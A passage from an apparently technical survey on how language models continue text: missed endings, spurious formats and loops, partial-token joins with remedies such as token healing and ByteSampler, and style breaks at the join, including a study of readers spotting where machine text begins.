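| Writing code | 0.08% | 0.95% | 4.32% |
| Solving a mathematics problem | 0.73% | 1.05% | 0.36% |

The chat versions of the same models almost never reached the limit. The rate was zero in ten of the twelve combinations and at most 0.12% in the other two. More recent models can also stop reliably when the limit is much higher. *GVS5H* (2026) reports that none of 500 single attempts at coding tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra reached a limit of 128,000 tokens.

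These figures set a lower bound on missed endings, because a text can run far past its natural end and still stop before the limit. The passages that the Baidu model added after correct answers averaged about 630 characters, and this kind of count would have missed most of them. But some of the texts that reached the limit may have been stuck in loops, which is a different reason for not ending.

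Code is a stricter test because the surrounding program often shows exactly where the missing piece ends. *Codev-Bench* (2024) gives examples of models that wrote the right line and then kept writing. In one case, the program needed only the symbol "+=", but the model wrote a different assignment followed by a new branch. In another, nothing was missing, but the model added two lines.

Many evaluations hide this fault by trimming the output before scoring it. The software in *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), a study of translation between programming languages, deletes everything after the end of a function unless the next line starts another function. This is reasonable for testing whether the code works, but the score doesn't show whether the model would have stopped.

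### Completion traps

Whether a text has ended depends on what kind of text it is. "Thanks, see you Thursday" could end an email, but a novel would probably continue after that line. A model that misjudges the kind of document can therefore stop in the wrong place, even if it was trained well on endings.

Cheng and colleagues call one group of such errors *completion traps*. They prompted base models with a request for a creative solution to a problem facing Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. None of the three outputs they quote contains a solution. Llama-3.1-8B produced only a question about how Clara could decide what to do. Gemma-3-12B produced marking instructions, with partial credit for good ideas that might just work. Qwen3-8B wrote a line about enticing donors that ended in a colon, with nothing after it. The first two are sensible continuations of an exercise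 sheet, which can end there because the student writes the answer.

Coding prompts led to a more extreme version of this problem. Programmers often put a line of three backticks before and after a block of code. When a prompt ended with the closing backticks, the base models frequently returned nothing. Cheng and colleagues think the models treated the closing backticks as a sign that the document had ended, which is plausible because a solution to a programming exercise may well end with its code. They removed the closing backticks from the prompts so that the models would write code, but they don't report how often the outputs were empty or test other explanations.

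Chat models made the reverse error, sometimes replying to an unfinished sentence instead of finishing it. The researchers had sent the sentences inside the chat template, as if a user had typed them. In these replies, the models commented on the scene, offered to say more or asked what the user wanted. The replies ended properly, so the models' near-zero rates of running to the length limit don't show that they are better at continuing a text.

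### Inferring the kind of document

A short calculation shows how a prefix can lead a model to the wrong format. Suppose a model's training data contains only three kinds of document, and a prefix begins "A ferry leaves the harbour at nine." By Bayes' rule, the probability of each kind given the prefix is proportional to

P(kind) × P(prefix | kind)

The first factor is how common that kind of document is, and the second is how often such documents begin this way. The figures in this table are invented.

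| Kind of document | Share of training data | Documents that begin this way, per million | Probability after this sentence | Probability after a second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 60% | 1 | 20.7% | 92.3% |
| Travel writing | 30% | 1 | 10.3% | 4.6% |
| Arithmetic exercises | 10% | 20 | 69.0% | 3.1% |

Exercises are the rarest kind of text here, but they often begin with a vehicle leaving somewhere at a stated time, so an exercise is the best guess after one sentence. The second sentence is "Mr Dunne had not slept." The last column assumes that this sentence is 10 times as likely in fiction as in travel writing, and 100 times as likely in fiction as in an exercise, which makes fiction clearly the most likely kind.

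A model needn't contain a list of formats or carry out this calculation. But training rewards it for matching the probabilities of real documents, and those probabilities have this structure:

P(next token | prefix) = Σ P(kind | prefix) × P(next token | prefix, kind)

The sum runs over all kinds of document, and a short prefix rules out fewer of them than a long one, so it is more likely to be followed by spurious structure. A change of format also tends to last, because the model conditions each new token on the ones it has already generated. Once the sampler has picked an opening brace, for example, JSON is by far the most likely kind of text to follow.

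Even a small chance of such a switch adds up over a long continuation. If a model gives a brace a probability of 0.1% at the end of each sentence, pure sampling has an 18% chance of picking at least one in 200 sentences. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes most of this risk, because it usually excludes such an unlikely token. It doesn't help when the model gives the wrong format the highest probability.

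The chat template is also a very informative part of the text the model reads. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models, 50 times each, to "Write a metaphor about time". With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The request was the same in both cases, so the template must have narrowed the range of likely texts.

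### What models write after almost no prefix

With a nearly empty prefix, the output depends mostly on the model's prior probability for each kind of document. The main experiment by Kwon and Zou comes close to measuring these probabilities. They wrote 36 openings in six styles, including "Anyway,", "Shall we explore something?", "This paper discusses" and single punctuation marks. Each of sixteen models generated 16,000 continuations from randomly chosen openings, giving 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The researchers sampled without a chat template, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. One of the sixteen models then labelled all the texts by subject.

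The subjects differed greatly between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. One continuation of "In fact," worked through what seemed to be a programming contest problem. Meta's Llama models wrote literature most often, but it made up only 9.1% of their texts. Religious texts made up 4.6% of the output from DeepSeek's models, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen's models stood out for writing multiple-choice exam questions, including the answer options.

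Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's developers trained it on large amounts of exam material. Their suggestion fits the calculation above, in which common kinds of document start with a higher probability, but the output alone can't confirm it. Later training on questions and answers could have a similar effect, and all sixteen models had some training beyond the base stage.

The style of the opening also affected the topic. Phrases such as "The findings demonstrate" led to more medicine and biology, as one would expect if the models infer a kind of document from the prefix, since medical papers often use such phrases. Conversational openings and lone punctuation marks mostly led to mathematics and programming. This is more surprising, because programming problems rarely start with "You know,". It suggests that a weak cue doesn't always outweigh a strong general tendency toward these subjects.

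Strictly speaking, few of these texts contain spurious structure, because "Anyway," calls for neither a story nor an exam question. The experiment shows which formats models fall back on when the prefix gives little indication of what should follow, but not how often they would continue a page of memoir with an exam.

### Artefacts inside the loops

In the same experiment, 6.8% of texts overall contained what Kwon and Zou call degenerate text, meaning a loop of at least five copies of the same phrase. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. These figures do not measure how often spurious formats appeared, because a well-formed exam sheet or JSON file would count only if it looped.

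The phrases repeated in the loops often came from formats that nothing in the opening called for. The percentages in this table are shares of each family's looping texts, not of all its texts.

| | DeepSeek | Llama | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases such as "let me know" | 0.6% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| Answer phrases such as "final answer is" | 0.3% | 4.5% | under 0.01% | 6.1% |
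| Average length of the repeated phrase, in characters | 143 | 218 | 42 | 250 |

Qwen got stuck in a loop in 10.3% of texts, and 27.8% of those loops included a polite phrase, which is about 2.9% of all its texts. Many of these loops also contained emojis, which never appeared alongside polite phrases in the GPT-OSS loops. The phrases GPT-OSS repeated are short because so many consist of formatting. Empty code blocks, which have opening and closing marks but nothing between them, made up 34% of them.

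The polite phrases probably also involve a missed ending. In one text, "I think we've reached a good stopping point" is followed by a goodbye, a wish for a great day, and the start of another goodbye. In a normal chat, the reply would end right after the first goodbye. Developers train a chat model to stop there with examples in the chat template, so omitting the template may weaken the cue to stop but not the habit of signing off. Kwon and Zou didn't test this, but it would explain why loops form around phrases that normally come last.

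Some repeated passages were requests to follow accounts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, like those at the bottom of a web page. Most of the links the models produced did not work, but one Llama text included the addresses of a Facebook account and an Instagram account that the researchers could open in January 2026. This is good evidence that at least some of these passages came from the training data, since a model is unlikely to produce two working addresses by chance.

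### Was the chat log memorised or invented?

The clearest example of JSON in the experiment is a looping text from a DeepSeek model. It is a record with two entries, a mathematics question labelled as coming from a human and its solution labelled as coming from "gpt". Kwon and Zou suggest that the model may have memorised the record from its training data or made up a plausible one.

The model almost certainly learned the layout from its training data. The field names match those of ShareGPT, a format for sharing and storing chatbot conversations, and a model is very unlikely to produce them by accident. So the two explanations concern the content. A model trained on thousands of such records could fill the familiar layout with a new question.

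Finding the whole question and solution in a public dataset would strongly support memorisation. Not finding them would prove little unless DeepSeek's training data could be searched. Another test would compare the probabilities the model gives to this exact question and to versions with different numbers. If the model had memorised the record, the original numbers should be far more probable than the alternatives. Kwon and Zou report neither test, and the repetition doesn't show whether the model memorised the record, since models loop on invented sentences as readily as on real ones.

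The label "gpt" also does not establish who or what wrote the solution. Kwon and Zou point out that it appears to attribute the solution to ChatGPT, but the label is part of the format, and people use the same format for conversations with other models. The record therefore suggests that the training data included chat logs in this layout.

### Product reviews and leftover chatbot code

Exam questions and sign-offs recur across thousands of texts in this experiment, but product reviews are not among the patterns that Kwon and Zou describe. A review can also be what the user requested. Salesforce trained CTRL, a model it released in 2019, on documents that each began with a label for their source or type, including one for reviews. If a prefix begins with that label, a star rating is a correct continuation.

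Published text contains many examples of out-of-place formatting, but most have a different cause. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide maintained by the site's editors, lists code that chatbots have left in articles. Since February 2025, some sentences have ended in "turn0search0" or similar code. ChatGPT uses these codes for links to its sources, and a link can turn back into code when someone copies the answer. Other articles contain the word "oaicite", which the guide attributes to a bug, or a fragment of JSON that was meant to connect a sentence to its source.

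That JSON looks like spurious structure, but it was a code that the model's own software should have turned into a link, not a wrong guess about the document. Many chatbots also use Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and headings with number signs. The chat window displays this formatting correctly, but Wikipedia uses a different system and shows the raw symbols. In both cases, the format suited the place where the model wrote it, and the fault appeared when a person moved the text.

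Unfilled templates are another example. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing quotes a letter complaining about an article on "[Entertainer's Name]" and a draft from August 2026 that still contains an instruction to add the address of a YouTube channel. A form letter with blanks can be a good answer to a vague request, but here the user forgot to fill them in. The guide collects examples but gives no rates, so it doesn't show how common these leftovers are. It also warns that many people write Markdown themselves.

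A model's private reasoning can also leak into its answer. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests how well models know different versions of programming libraries, attributes slightly higher failure rates in Claude Sonnet models to such leaks. The reasoning text broke the expected format, so the scoring software could not find the answer.

### Prefixes that call for a list or a table

The definition of spurious structure should also identify the cases where a format does belong, some of which are easy to recognize. A list or timetable should follow "Thursday's sailings were as follows:", and a paragraph about the weather would be a failure. A prefix of three dated entries from a ship's log should be followed by a fourth.

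Other prefixes allow more than one format. After "Mr Dunne took the clipboard and read out the names.", a writer might list the names in a column or describe how people reacted to hearing theirs, and neither would be spurious. A workable test is to estimate what share of documents with this opening would continue in a given format. People will disagree about close cases, but any estimate for JSON after the clipboard sentence would be close to zero.

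A format that belongs in the text must also end in the right place. If a story contains a ferry timetable, the timetable should stop after the last sailing and the story should resume. If the model adds sailings for the rest of the year, it has missed an ending inside the document, which no end-of-text token marks. The model has to infer where the timetable ends from its content, as with any other list.

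Blocks of code have explicit closing marks, but a block can still close too early. If it contains an example of another block, both may use the same three backticks, and the mark meant to close the inner block then closes the outer one. The rest of the code appears as ordinary text. *LatentMD* (2026) tests nine models on this problem and examines whether the cause is the nesting itself or the use of identical marks. A longer row of backticks around the outer block avoids the problem, but a model that generates one token at a time has to write that row before the inner block and can't go back to lengthen it.

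The hardest case for the definition is a prefix that suggests a kind of text the writer doesn't want. A novelist might begin with "A ferry leaves the harbour at nine." and get back a question about the ferry's average speed, with four possible answers. By the test above, the question isn't spurious, because many texts that begin this way are exercises. But it is useless to the novelist, who would do better to add the sentence about Mr Dunne and try again.

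## Joins broken by the division of text into tokens

A continuation can also go wrong because of where the prefix ends. After "natural language processin", the obvious next letter is "g", but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are you going to finish that?* that Llama-3.2-1B gives it a probability of only 0.2%. The cause is a *partial token*, text at the end of the prefix that the model normally reads only as part of a longer token.

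### How the right letter becomes improbable

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) describe in *SuperBPE*. The method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. For example, "t" and "he" might merge into "the". The finished tokenizer applies these merges in the same order to every text, so a given text always produces the same tokens.

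Llama's tokenizer splits the unfinished word " processin" into " process" and "in". The model never saw a "g" follow these two tokens in training, because the tokenizer always encoded " processing" as one token. The model therefore predicts that the next letter is not "g", which fits the token sequences in its training data but is wrong for this word.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates the effect with an artificial language of As and Bs and a tokenizer that merges two As in a row into the token "AA". The single token "A" therefore occurs only when the next letter isn't another A. A model trained on these tokens never writes an A after the token "A", however common double As are in the original text.

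The problem can arise whenever this condition fails:

encode(prefix) + encode(continuation) = encode(prefix + continuation)

Here "encode" turns text into tokens, and the plus sign joins two pieces end to end. In the example, the left side ends in the tokens " process", "in" and "g", and the right side in " processing". Both spell the same text, but the model gives the left side a probability of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the right side 4.77 × 10⁻⁸, about 30 million times as high. The low probability of "g" accounts for a factor of about 500, and only this part of the gap affects the continuation. The rest comes from the unusual tokens in the prefix, which are already fixed when the model starts to write.

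### Why a prompt shouldn't end with a space

The usual advice not to end a prompt with a space has the same explanation, because the space is normally the start of the next word's token. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 the opening "In the kingdom of the blind, the". With greedy decoding, the model gave the token " one" a probability of 98% and completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. When they added a space to the end of the opening, the probability of "one" fell to 0.00005%, and the model wrote "ills of the world are seen", which a reader who didn't know the proverb might not recognize as an error.

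Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, tested StableLM with prefixes that end partway through a token. In the examples published with Guidance, a program for controlling language models, the model continued "I read a book about" followed by a space with a crossed-out "the" and then a second "the". Another prefix stopped at the colon of a web address beginning "http:". StableLM's vocabulary has a single token for "://", so the model put a space before the two slashes instead of writing them directly after the colon. Only one of five random samples from this prefix gave a valid address. Two others started a new line, one with the marks that open a code block and one with what looks like the name of a web page. A partial token can therefore also lead to spurious structure.

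According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude, a prefill that ends in a space causes an error. This applies only to older models, because Claude 4.6 and later don't accept prefill at all, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). In an ordinary chat, the template's special tokens separate the user's text from the reply, so a partial token at the end of the user's message isn't joined to the first word of the reply.

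### Why English prefixes mostly escape

Before merging anything, most tokenizers split text to the left of each space, and no token can cross a split. So a token can start with a space but can't run from one word into the next. If a prefix ends with a whole word and no trailing space, and the continuation begins with another word, the prefix ends where the tokenizer would have put a boundary anyway.

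Lundberg and Ribeiro found that about 70% of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens are also the beginning of a longer token. Ending a prompt on one of these tokens biases the model against the longer ones, but this is usually harmless after a finished word. Ending on the token " the" makes " these" less likely, but a writer who typed "the" and stopped probably meant "the". The bias does harm when the writer stopped partway through a word or address. For instance, a prompt ending in "http" makes "https" less likely.

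Punctuation may be an exception in English prose. GPT-2 has a single token for a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. If a prefix ends with the full stop in a line of dialogue, the model should be less likely to close the quotation, though none of these studies measured how often that happens.

Prefixes cut at an arbitrary character are much riskier. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) took random 100-character pieces from a mostly English collection, and about 80% ended in the middle of a word. Such cuts could affect experiments on other failures. Mahaut and Franzon, for example, studied loops with prefixes cut after 50 characters, many of which probably ended inside a word. Programmers also pause in the middle of a name, and Jackson's *Character Prefix Conditioning* describes the resulting errors as a problem for the code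 editor Cursor.

### Chinese, German and code

In some kinds of text, even a prefix that ends on a complete word can end partway through a token. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a tokenizer can merge characters from neighbouring words. German builds long words out of shorter ones, such as *Eigelb* (egg yolk) from *Ei* (egg) and *gelb* (yellow), but one tokenizer divides *Eigelb* into " E", "igel" and "b". In code, several punctuation marks in a row often form one token, such as the "():" at the end of a Python function's first line.

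Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens in Wikipedia articles and samples of code. For Chinese and German, the table gives the share of word boundaries that fall within a token, including boundaries between the parts of German compounds. For Python, it gives the share of punctuation marks that end partway through a token.

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14% | 3% | 25% |
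| OLMo 2 | 15% | 8% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 | 20% | 7% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 4% | 64% |
| Llama 3 | 25% | 38% | 68% |
| Hunyuan | 25% | 37% | 66% |

Chinese vocabulary size alone doesn't determine the rate. Hunyuan has about ten times as many Chinese tokens as Llama 3, but nearly the same rate.

### Failing to repeat a sentence

Xu and colleagues measured the damage using prefixes with only one correct continuation. They showed a model a sentence or a piece of code, asked it to repeat the text and supplied the beginning of the repetition. The supplied part ended on a complete word or punctuation mark, but partway through a token. For comparison, they cut it back to the previous token boundary, which gave the model slightly less information and slightly more text to produce. The last column, calculated from their average log probabilities, shows how many times less probable the correct next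 token typically was after the partial token.

| Model and text | Correct after a partial token | Correct after cutting back | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 15% | 94% | 1,800 times |
| Qwen3-32B, German | 16% | 89% | 740 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 27% | 88% | 65 times |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 5% | 88% | 1,900 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 5% | 99% | 930 times |
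| Gemma-3-4B, code | 4% | nearly 100% | 10 times |

Gemma's result on code shows that a fairly small fall in the right token's probability can be enough to cause an error, because greedy decoding chooses another token once that token is more probable.

These failures are striking because models usually copy too readily. A likely reason is that the induction heads have less to match, because the sentence to be copied contains the whole token, while the prefix ends with a different token that spells only its beginning.

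The test includes only boundaries that cause trouble, so the accuracy figures don't describe all Chinese or German prefixes. If Qwen's 20% mismatch rate for Chinese applied to these sentences, and the other boundaries did no harm, a cut at a random word boundary would lower accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. Accuracy also fell by 31 to 71 points when the models had to translate or write new code instead of copying. Those scores are harder to interpret because a continuation could differ from the reference and still be good.

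Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits words, and so assigns a lower probability to "g" after " process" and "in". That fits the results, but they didn't test it separately, and the largest model in their main results has only 32 billion parameters.

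The errors vary. After the Chinese for "it is", Qwen3-32B left out the word for "a" before the noun. After the German *Reise* (travel), it added *berichter*, making an odd compound for a travel reporter, where the original had *Reiseliteratur* (travel literature). In code, models sometimes wrote a space instead of a full stop, or skipped a character. English prefixes that end partway through a word can lead to misspellings. Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B continued "Hello wor" with "l" and then a comma. These errors appear exactly at the join, unlike a gradual drift in style or topic.

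### Token healing

The simplest remedy is to let the model choose the last token of the prefix again. Lundberg and Ribeiro call this *token healing*:

1. Tokenize the prefix.
2. Remove the last token.
3. Choose the next token only from those that begin with the removed text.
4. Continue as usual.

In the proverb example, this removes the final space and requires the next token to start with a space. The most probable such token is " one", and GPT-2 completes the proverb.

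Going back one token isn't always enough to repair the join. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prefix "Hello, worl", which its tokenizer divides into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and requires the next token to begin with "l". The most probable such token after " wor" is "l" itself, which restores the original tokens, and the model continues to "Hello, worlwide".

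Token healing can also fail on *Eigelb* (German for "egg yolk"). If " Ei" is a single token, healing removes it from the end of the prompt and then accepts only tokens that begin with " Ei". This excludes the shorter token " E", which starts the normal encoding of *Eigelb*.

*Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) addresses both problems. The method removes the prompt's last several tokens and lets the model replace them with shorter ones, as long as together they reproduce the removed text. But removing more tokens doesn't always help. When Hayase and colleagues had OLMo2-1B predict the next character of English text, accuracy was 72% after removing one token, 76% after two and 75% after four. They suspect that the model often reproduces the removed text with an unusual series of tokens, which harms its predictions.

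### Adding up every way to write the prefix

Exact methods avoid having to decide how far to go back. They consider every token sequence that *covers* the prefix, which means that its text begins with the prefix and only its last token may run past the end. For "Hello, worl", one such sequence is "Hello", "," and " world". The probability of the prefix as a string of characters is the sum over all these sequences:

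P(prefix) = Σ P(t₁ … tₙ)

The probability of a continuation then follows from two such sums:

P(continuation | prefix) = P(prefix + continuation) / P(prefix)

To generate text, the program picks one covering sequence at random, in proportion to its probability, and lets the model continue from there as usual. Vieira and colleagues found 36,608 sequences that cover "Hello, worl" in GPT-2's vocabulary. The one ending in " world" has 98.2% of the total probability, so the program nearly always supplies the missing "d".

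The number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prefix, so computing the full sum is rarely practical. Vieira and colleagues approximate it by following only the most probable groups of sequences. Keeping more than about eight groups brought little improvement, but they measured the error against a run with 128 groups, not against the exact answer.

Hayase and colleagues' program, ByteSampler, shortens the calculation in another way, by keeping only sequences that the tokenizer could produce. With byte-pair encoding, the program can identify these by checking each pair of neighbouring tokens, and only the last few tokens of the prefix remain uncertain. It has to do this calculation only once, at the join. For 100-character pieces of text, ByteSampler processed an average of 24.2 tokens, compared with 23.5 with no remedy and about 2 × 10³⁰ for the full sum.

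The next table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the copying test and two smaller models' accuracy at predicting the next character after a random cut.

| Test | No remedy | Token healing | ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying Chinese | 15% | 99% | 100% |
| Copying German | 16% | 83% | 100% |
| Copying code | 5% | 94% | 100% |
| Next character, English | 29% | 72% | 82% |
| Next character, Chinese | 33% | 49% | 53% |

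ByteSampler did better on the copying test than cutting the prefix back by hand, presumably because it uses the characters that cutting back discards. The next-character scores are lower because nobody can predict every character of an unfamiliar text.

ByteSampler's sum is exact only if the model gives no probability to sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. Vieira and colleagues found that this probability isn't negligible. On 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, including such sequences improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte (lower is better). The perfect copying scores suggest that leaving these sequences out does little harm at the join. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends the exact approach from characters to other units, such as whole words.

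### Changing the tokens themselves

Developers can also train a model on unusual token boundaries by randomly varying how some words or punctuation are split. Lundberg and Ribeiro say this makes models more robust but doesn't remove the bias. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some punctuation tokens to reduce the bias, but published no test of the effect.

Tokenizers that let a token span several words could make the problem more common in English, because a prefix that ends on a whole word may still end on a partial token. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, trained a code model with a tokenizer that doesn't split text at spaces or line breaks. The model solved 0.1% of HumanEval problems without token healing and 18.8% with a version that goes back as many tokens as necessary. With Llama's tokenizer,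 healing made almost no difference (22.6% and 22.8%). Liu and colleagues' tokenizer, SuperBPE, learns ordinary tokens first and then adds ones that span several words, such as "by accident". It needs up to 33% fewer tokens for the same text, and their model scored 4 points higher on average over 30 tests.

The opposite approach is to make every byte a token, so that no token can be left half finished. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to byte tokens. The converted model kept most of the original's ability but wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the speed. It also repeated itself in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions.

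## Breaks of style and topic at the join, and how readers and software find them

A join can fail even when the tokens are intact and the format is right, as with the brochure about ferry delays in the first section. A *break* at the join is a change in register, vocabulary, sentence length, viewpoint or subject with no basis in the prefix. These breaks affect whole sentences, unlike partial tokens, which damage the first few characters of a continuation.

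The condition about reasons is the important part of the definition, because good writers change all of these things constantly.

### When a change is not a break

If the ferry story stops at a row of asterisks, the continuation could reasonably start a new scene, switch narrators or jump twenty years, and carrying on with the folding chairs might be the odder choice. The same jump is a break if the prefix stops in the middle of the scene. Some novelists do jump without warning, so the judgement rests, as it does for spurious structure, on an estimate of how many texts with this opening would change in this way at this point. That number could be high if the opening is twenty pages by an author who keeps changing the subject.

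A quotation also justifies a change, but only until the quotation ends. After "The notice on the harbour office door read:", a continuation should sound like a harbour authority, then return to the narrator's voice when the notice is over. If the official tone carries on past that point, the continuation contains a break some way after the join.

Breaks are harder to judge in texts by two people. In an exchange of letters, the prefix contains two voices, and the greeting or signature shows which one comes next. A letter from Tom in Anna's voice is a break, even though Anna's voice appears in the prefix. A report by two colleagues may have no such signs. If one takes over from the other mid-chapter, the style can change for no reason visible in the text. This also meets the definition of a break, although no machine was involved. A break is therefore evidence that the source of the text changed,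 and only indirectly evidence of a language model.

### The pull of a model's usual style

Breaks occur partly because models have their own writing habits. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had chat models complete Wikipedia articles from their first 256 words and news articles from their first 180. They used software to analyse the grammar of millions of sentences, measuring for example how deeply phrases nest and how many kinds of phrase a sentence contains.

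The averages were fairly close, with 24.9 words per sentence in the original Wikipedia articles and 23.2 in Llama 2's versions. The spread differed more clearly, as the models' sentences varied less than the human ones on nearly every measure and had fewer extreme cases on several. For instance, sentences with a whole clause as their subject are grammatical but rare in English, and the models may have produced even fewer than the human writers did.

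Ju and colleagues found that the Wikipedia and news articles written by models were, by most measures, slightly more complex than the originals. The models' answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm 5", written from the title alone, were about as simple as the originals or simpler. The models seem to exaggerate the style of each genre rather than drag every text towards the same neutral style. If so, a break in style is most likely when the writer of the prefix is untypical of the genre, because the continuation can suit the genre better than the prefix does.

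The researchers also read samples and found that Llama 2 replaced British spellings with American ones, praised its subjects despite Wikipedia's neutrality rule, and often ended with a conclusion. Its article on the letter A ends by calling A "an important and versatile letter". News articles had extra quotations from famous people such as Warren Buffett, and sometimes ended like advertisements. The study gives no counts for these features. Because it compared whole collections of text, it shows how much the style differed overall but not how much of the change happened at the join. All the models had instruction training, so the study can't separate the effects of that training from those of learning to predict documents.

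### Chat habits and the two-model experiment

Chat models have a further problem because they have learned to answer text rather than continue it. *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Voznyuk and Konovalov, 2024) reproduces some broken joins from a competition on finding machine-written text. One prefix was a note to a scientific paper's authors, who seem to have submitted it twice, and ended with "Pls advise". The model started a new sentence, "Could you please clarify if this is a mistake", which repeated the question much more formally. Another prefix ended with "The novelty of the approach was", and the model began by repeating those words.

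*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests joins more systematically, using a system designed to make chatbots respond faster on smartwatches and smart glasses. A tiny model on the device writes the first few words of a reply, and a far larger model on a server finishes it. The user has already seen the opening, so the larger model can't change it.

The researchers say a chat model would by default treat such an opening as a complete message and respond to it, perhaps by restating, evaluating or contradicting it. They therefore tell the larger model that its text will directly follow the opening and that it must first finish any incomplete sentence. The instructions also have to stop it from repeating the context, commenting on the text or starting again with a new opening.

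GPT-4o graded the combined replies from 1 to 5. These are the averages for a tiny model with 28 million parameters and a large one, Qwen3-235B:

| Length of the opening | Coherence across the join | Consistency of tone |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 words | 4.41 | 4.79 |
| Up to 8 words | 4.34 | 4.74 |
| Up to 16 words | 4.07 | 4.51 |

Qwen3-235B also had to correct the opening more often as it got longer, in 3.7%, 8.4% and then 16.4% of replies. This is probably because the tiny model makes more mistakes the longer it writes, and the larger model has to accommodate them. The trend seems the opposite of what one would expect with human prefixes, where more text gives the model more context. The smaller Qwen2.5-72B had a higher average score than Qwen3-235B in every setting, so a larger model didn't necessarily produce a better join.

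Fifteen people compared replies whose first eight words came from the tiny model with replies that Qwen3-235B wrote alone. They preferred the joint reply 28% of the time and the single-model reply 23% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. So a chat model can continue someone else's sentence smoothly if its instructions explain the task. But eight words contain little style to match, and both models were writing ordinary chatbot replies, so continuing a memoir is much harder.

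### Details that drop out

A continuation can match the style of the prefix and still be inconsistent with its content. Older models such as GPT-2, which made little use of distant text, were particularly prone to this. The problem is easy to see in recipes because they begin with a list of ingredients. For example, a later step might add cream when the list has none.

That example comes from *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), the largest study up to that point of whether people can find the join.

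### Readers guessing where the machine begins

The study was run as a game. A player saw a sentence by a human author, then further sentences one at a time, up to ten in all. A language model might take over at some point and write the rest. After each sentence, the player decided whether a person or a machine had written it. Choosing "machine" ended the round and revealed the answer. The player could also give a reason, from a list or in their own words.

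A guess earned five points if it located the join exactly, 5 − n points (but never less than zero) if it was n sentences late, and nothing if it was early. The openings came from *New York Times* articles, amateur stories on Reddit, recipes and speeches by American presidents. The join was equally likely to fall after any of the ten sentences, so about a tenth of the texts were entirely human.

The players were 241 students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania, who earned course credit. Some found that they could earn points without effort by always choosing the last option, so the researchers removed long runs of identical guesses. After this and other filtering, 21,646 guesses about 7,257 texts remained.

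Players found the exact join 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Their average score was 2.08, against 1.31 by chance. In rounds that contained machine text, they chose a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time, whereas random guessing would do so half the time. Players often noticed the change a sentence or more after it happened, as one would expect if the first generated sentence is often unremarkable.

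To check that players could do the task at all, the researchers replaced the continuation in some news rounds with part of a different, randomly chosen news article. They expected the switch to be trivial to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of five, though this was higher than their average for any language model. A complete change of subject is apparently easy to miss when the text appears one sentence at a time, perhaps because real news articles also jump from one aspect of a story to another.

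The next table gives average scores by genre and sampler. A higher score means players found the join more easily. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, generated the text for the first three genres, and CTRL, a model of similar size, generated the text for the speeches.

| Genre | Greedy decoding | Top-p, p = 0.4 | Pure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.48 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| News | 1.68 | 1.79 | 2.20 |
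| Recipes | | 2.00 | |
| Speeches | | 2.17 | |

Pure sampling made the join much easier to find, which fits the earlier account of how unlikely tokens derail a text. The low scores for greedy decoding are more surprising, because it often leads to loops. The researchers used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which probably explains those scores. They also threw out any continuation containing a sentence without a verb, because the news continuations often degenerated into stock prices or lists of addresses. With loops and spurious structure mostly gone, the game measured how well people detect subtler faults.

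Model size also affected how well players found the join. For stories, they scored 2.26 when the small GPT-2 wrote the continuation and 1.65 when GPT-2 XL did. A second round of the game included the much larger GPT-3, but the scores didn't differ significantly from those for GPT-2 XL. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the game needs far more data to distinguish strong models, because players never see the whole text at once. Training GPT-2 XL on recipes nearly halved its perplexity on unseen recipes, but players found the join slightly more often, scoring 2.18 instead of 2.00.

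Players who received a detailed guide and credit that depended on their score improved with practice, while those who received only basic instructions and a fixed reward didn't. Since the two groups differed in both respects, the result doesn't show whether the guide or the incentive was responsible. In a survey afterwards, however, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score.

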